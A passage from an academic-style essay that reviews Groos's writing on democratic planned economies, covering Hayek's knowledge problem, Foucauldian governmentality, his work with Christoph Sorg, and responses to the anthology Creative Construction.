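New products are a further difficulty. Groos argues that anyone can post an idea in the catalogue and will get resources if people want it, much as in crowdfunding. This should work for a better bicycle, but it works less well for things nobody knows they want until they have tried them, which is the kind of discovery Hayek had in mind. Dapprich and Greenwood add an objection from defenders of markets, that private owners are careful with new ventures because they bear the losses. In Saros's economy, society would bear most of the losses from a failed idea.

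None of this shows that the model would fail. Groos argues from its design that it is feasible, without evidence from any test. Saros simulated the allocation of points in a 2019 preprint, which is on the reading list for the first interview, but Groos doesn't use it in the article.

### Freedom and the limits of technology

In the German essay, Groos calls his aim a "freie Planwirtschaft", a free planned economy. He thinks defenders of the market have one strong argument left, which equates markets with freedom, and that anyone who favours planning has to confront it. He sees freedom as social, in that people become free partly through their relations with others. But he doesn't want to dismiss the individual wishes that market liberals appealed to and, in his view, mostly failed to fulfil. He also accepts the criticism of the Soviet Union and East Germany for their hierarchy, lack of real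 democracy and treatment of individual and collective freedoms.

Groos also sees a practical use for democracy. Under capitalism, the threat of losing their livelihood pushes people to use their local knowledge. Without that pressure, they need another reason to contribute what they know, and he thinks only a real say in the economy can give them one. This is an interesting reply to Hayek because it makes participation the way to gather scattered knowledge. But people might not take part steadily enough, year after year.

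He also warns against a "solutionism" of the left, the belief that enough data will settle everything, and writes that technology cannot solve political problems. The title of the *Behemoth* article refers to an "age of technical feasibility", which might suggest otherwise, and some readers have treated the debate as one about technology. Berfelde and Blumenfeld group his 2021 work with research on how digital technology can help with the calculation problem. Stojanović, in *Von Ökonomiekritik zum Primat sozialer Kämpfe in modernen Planungsdebatten*, describes designs such as Saros's as technical utopias and gives priority to social struggles.

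Groos is closer to that view than his title implies. He thinks computers have made a distributed planned economy conceivable, but he expects people to achieve one by practising it, and he supports interim reforms as long as nobody mistakes them for the goal. He has no patience for "green growth", which he calls eyewash, or for any left-wing politics that avoids the question of who owns what.

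## Government by algorithm and the work with Christoph Sorg

Groos wrote his doctoral thesis on the "sociotechnical imaginaries" of algorithmic government. The subject is close to a belief he criticised on the left in 2021, that enough data will settle political questions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, when they compared nuclear policy in the United States and South Korea. An imaginary in this sense is a picture that ministries, companies and voters share and act on. In the American picture, the state kept a dangerous technology under control, while in the South Korean one, nuclear power would develop the nation.

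In a city governed by algorithm, software might use live data to set rents, bus routes and benefits. A sociologist would ask who finds that attractive and what they have to assume about the city's residents.

The thesis doesn't seem to be publicly available, even as an abstract, so its cases and conclusions are unknown. HIIG gives the last word of its title as "Government", while Groos wrote "Governance" in his own note for ZNetwork. "Government" better fits the vocabulary of the Kiel project he worked in, but the difference may only be due to translation.

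According to the DFG's summary of that project, an "art of government" is a body of thinking about how best to govern, and it becomes algorithmic when algorithms are a decisive part of the answer.

The researchers in the half of the project on regulation assume that laws help to make the algorithms they regulate. According to Kiel University, lawmakers write a certain picture of algorithms into legal norms, and the people who implement the norms then make the picture real. For instance, if a law is written on the assumption that somebody can explain every automated decision, a university may buy only software that produces explanations. Groos's topic belongs to the other half, but the same idea suggests that pictures of algorithmic government are worth studying before anyone has built such a government, because they influence what people build.

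### A positive account of governing

Scholars have mostly used the concept of governmentality to criticise, for example by showing how a job centre teaches unemployed people to treat themselves as small businesses. Groos also wants to use it for design. In the abstract of his Vienna talk, he proposes alternative governmentality as a framework for imagining and building post-capitalist futures, and calls it a "positive notion of governmentality beyond neoliberalism", where "positive" presumably means constructive.

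The abstract doesn't give his reasons, but Foucault raised the problem in a 1979 lecture, where he said that socialism had never had a governmentality of its own. He argued that socialists had borrowed their ways of governing from liberalism or the police state and would have to invent their own. Criticising the job centre, for example, doesn't explain how people should share out work without it.

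Groos has asked guests about alternative arts of government since the podcast's first year, when he discussed them with the philosopher Frieder Vogelmann. Later guests discussed anarchist and socialist versions. Herder, Maschewski and Nosthoff (*Futures of Critique*) published his 2021 article on planning in a special issue on governmentality and power in the digital age.

In 2024, he put the question to the political theorist Wendy Brown, a well-known critic of neoliberalism. The keywords for the Future Histories episode *Wendy Brown on the possibility of a socialist governmentality* include "veridiction", Foucault's word for the way a practice sorts true statements from false ones. Foucault thought the market had come to do this for liberal governments, because prices seemed to show them which policies were mistakes. A socialist government would need another way to find out when it was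 wrong. Elections can show this, but only every few years and for all its policies at once. Hayek's problem of knowledge therefore applies to the judgement of those who govern as well as to the supply of goods such as steel.

Groos wants to combine governmentality studies with research on democratic planning and on alternative organisations, such as cooperatives and collectives that do without ordinary management. The last two fields could complement each other, since planning theorists study how millions of strangers can coordinate, while organisation researchers study how a few dozen people share power and chores.

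The reading list in Future Histories' *Silke van Dyk im Gespräch über alternative Formen des Regierens* has several examples of the kind of practice he may have in mind: Barcelona en Comú, a citizens' platform that governed Barcelona; the Berlin campaign to expropriate large landlords; and a book on institutions without domination in stateless societies. It also links to an explanation of "balanced job complexes", in which every worker gets a mix of pleasant and unpleasant tasks, so a surgeon might spend some hours a week cleaning wards. This is governing in Foucault's sense, because someone who does both jobs will probably treat cleaners differently without being ordered to. The notes don't include Groos's or van Dyk's conclusions about any of these examples.

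Groos develops the idea in "Planning as an Art of Government", his chapter in *Creative Construction*. *Rethinking Economic Planning* (Groos and Sorg, 2024) places the chapter under "socialist governmentality", so he seems to use "socialist" and "alternative" for much the same project. The chapter's title suggests he treats planning as a way of guiding people as well as allocating goods. If so, he is continuing his criticism of Saros, whose bonuses for predictable shoppers he compared with nudging.

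That criticism also raises a problem for Groos, because an alternative governmentality would by definition guide people's conduct too. He can't reply that people should be left alone, because in Foucault's account people guide one another's conduct in every society. He would need to say what makes some guidance acceptable. He could say that people must be able to see the rules and change them, which would rule out most nudges. But this standard would not protect a minority from rules that the majority likes, and a meeting of colleagues can be more intrusive than a boss.

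In *Community-Kapitalismus* (2021), van Dyk and Tine Haubner argue that governments increasingly rely on unpaid neighbourly help to fill the gaps left by a shrinking welfare state. This raises another difficulty, because cooperative habits may keep the existing economy going instead of preparing people for a different one. Groos partly anticipated this in 2021, when he insisted that small-scale practice needs a plan for large-scale coordination. But his point doesn't settle which of these effects a particular activity has, such as volunteering at a food bank.

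In November 2025, Groos was due to speak about the transition from one form of society to another at a workshop on sustainable societies. According to his programme entry, *Governmentality of Transformations* (Groos, 2025), he planned to ask what forms of governing could support a just and democratic transition, and what they would mean for the exchange between scientists, politicians and the public. The entry does not include his answers.

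### Rethinking economic planning

Groos's main partner in the work on planning is Christoph Sorg, a sociologist at Humboldt University in Berlin. They edited a special issue of *Competition & Change*, published in 2025 as volume 29, issue 1. Their introduction, *Rethinking Economic Planning*, appeared online in 2024. Sorg is its first author, so its claims are not Groos's alone.

Groos and Sorg's history of the socialist calculation debate is better than the one Groos gave in 2021. They treat a story much like his earlier one as the "traditional narrative" and also describe how economists changed their minds about who had won. In the 1940s, many thought the socialists had won. Joseph Schumpeter saw nothing wrong with the "pure logic of socialism", and Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook explained how planners could find workable prices by trial and error.

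From the 1970s, when Western Keynesianism and Eastern state socialism were both in crisis, Austrian economists persuaded most of the profession that the dispute had always been about tacit knowledge. Even many critics of capitalism settled for market socialism. Groos and Sorg link this change to the rise of neoliberalism, which helps explain why Hayek's argument won when it did but doesn't show whether he was right.

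Between 1988 and the early 2000s, some socialists who disagreed with the new consensus developed what Groos and Sorg call a third alternative to market economies and state command. In Pat Devine's "negotiated coordination", representatives of everyone seriously affected, including steelworkers, customers and neighbours, would bargain over decisions such as whether to build a second steelworks. Cooperatives would still sell existing goods to one another, and the negotiators would use the figures from those sales.

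Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel would have workers' councils propose what to make and consumers' councils propose what to use. If the councils asked for more steel than the workers offered, a technical board would raise the price of steel and everyone would revise their proposals, repeating this until supply met demand. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, whose computed plan Groos criticised in 2021, would have a central agency calculate several complete plans and put them to a referendum. In David Laibman's model, the centre and the workplaces pass information back and forth. The centre mainly sets prices, and tries to ensure that whatever benefits a workplace also benefits society.

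Devine, Albert and Hahnel, and Laibman all keep prices of some kind, and Devine keeps markets for goods that cooperatives already produce. They object to capitalism mainly because of who decides on investment and how. This makes democratic planning less exotic than it first sounds, and harder to distinguish from market socialism than Groos's earlier writing implied.

Groos and Sorg, both sociologists, use the word "planning" broadly to mean deliberate coordination, in contrast to the unplanned results of competition. It covers a corporation that directs its suppliers, a government with an industrial policy, a central bank, and a future society that decides democratically what to produce. This broad definition lets them argue that planning already exists in capitalism and has recently been growing. Large firms kept control of production through logistics software and the internet even as they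 handed much of it to suppliers in the late twentieth century, a change that looked like a victory for markets.

Evidence for one kind of planning is of little use in judging another. A company that tells its suppliers what to deliver and when has shown that such coordination is technically possible, but the suppliers had no vote on it. Groos and Sorg admit that researchers on corporate planning and on state planning have mostly ignored each other, and that few in either group have engaged with the debate on a post-capitalist economy.

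They report that most newer writers on digital planning are more interested in networks that let people coordinate directly than in computing power. Stefan Meretz and Simon Sutterlütti, for example, rely on "stigmergic" signals, which are traces that people leave in a shared environment for others to act on. Ants do this with scent, and Wikipedia editors do it when they mark a gap in an article.

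Other writers argue that ecological crisis makes planning necessary, whether or not computers make it easy. One argument is that stopping climate change would require price changes so fast and so large that markets would no longer work properly. Another is that deliberately shrinking harmful industries requires somebody to decide which ones to shrink and to find other work for their workers. Neither argument shows that democratic planning would be quick enough, and the war economies that some writers take as a model were rather undemocratic.

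The special issue has six articles besides the introduction. Sorg wrote one of them, and Groos wrote none. The first three deal with investment, calculation and innovation, and the rest add political, social and ecological questions. Max Grünberg, who had discussed the "planning demon" on the podcast, also contributed.

Groos and Sorg argue that most theorists describe a finished post-capitalist society but say little about the social movements that might bring it about. These theorists also concentrate on factories and overlook the huge amount of necessary work that people do at home, which Groos and Sorg call an "economist and class-reductionist tendency". They pay too little attention to planning in the global South and East, such as Yugoslav socialism and participatory planning in the Indian state of Kerala. Groos's own 2021 article has some of the same gaps. He saw that Saros's catalogue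 suits care work badly, but he didn't propose an alternative.

### *Creative Construction* and its critics

The anthology *Creative Construction* fills some of these gaps. The title reverses Schumpeter's "creative destruction", his phrase for new firms ruining old ones. Bristol University Press advertises democratic planning as a way to "effectively address the multiple crises of our time". This is more a hope than a finding, since no country has tried any of the models nationally.

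Besides the editors, 23 people contributed to its 17 chapters, according to the table of contents in Schweitzer. The first part presents models, the second discusses how to get there, including in housing and care, and the third covers subjects such as degrowth, nature and children. Several contributors had been guests on Future Histories. Groos's conversation with Evgeny Morozov, "Discovery Beyond Competition", shares its title with their 2023 podcast episode and presumably grew out of it. Groos also interviewed Eva von Redecker for the book, and Sorg interviewed the philosopher Nancy Fraser.

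The contributors agree that capitalism needs replacing but disagree about what the hard part is. Morozov thinks it is invention, and that digital planners spend too much effort matching a given supply with a given demand when they should be looking for new ways to produce things that don't exist yet. Samia Mohammed and Heide Lutosch object that planning theorists tend to leave out care and housework. Lutosch writes about looking after children in a liberated society, which catalogues and input-output tables don't describe well.

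They also differ on scale and technology. Sorg asks whether democratic planning could work in a single country and looks towards a "negotiated globalization". Simon Schaupp proposes AI planning as a "sensing device" for a degrowth economy. This seems to mean that AI would detect needs and ecological damage while people would still make the decisions, though choosing what to detect also requires judgement.

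Brumaire published the German edition in 2026. Literaturforum im Brecht-Haus' *Demokratische Planwirtschaft als Alternative zum Kapitalismus?* (2026) describes it as a two-volume project that combines theory with practical examples. Sorg discussed the book at the Literaturforum in Berlin on 7 May with Nina Scholz and Rabea Berfelde, another contributor. Future Histories announced an evening on the book at Hamburg's Nachtasyl for 11 June.

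The academic response so far has come mainly from people who already work on planning. The working paper *On Democratic Economic Planning and Macroeconomic Transformation* cites Groos and Sorg as part of a "dynamic academic debate" and then surveys the economic tools a government could use during a transition out of capitalism.

The economist Cédric Durand is more critical, although he co-wrote a chapter of the book. Durand (2025), in *The Problem of Knowledge in the Anthropocene*, counts both the article and the anthology as part of a revival of interest in planning, but thinks scholars have barely examined what planners would need to know. He begins with Hayek, who relied on losses to correct people's mistakes. Durand objects that ecological damage often occurs elsewhere and much later, so the factory owner who caused it never bears the loss. Some damage also accelerates past a threshold,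 and then correction comes too late for everyone.

Hayek conceded that a government may know more than private owners about the future of a natural resource. He thought it should pass that knowledge on to the owners, which he considered easier than collecting everything they knew in one place. Durand replies, following the philosopher John O'Neill, that experts such as climate scientists also depend on tacit knowledge, which they gain through years of training and can't pass on in a short document.

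This is a good argument against leaving the climate to markets, but it also raises a problem for democratic planning. In Saros's economy, which Groos defended in 2021, citizens vote on ecological ceilings that scientists have drawn up. If a mine owner can't absorb what the scientists know, most voters can't either, and they will have to trust the scientists on much of it. Durand accepts that planners always have to work with limited and divided knowledge, and he sketches institutions to help them do this.
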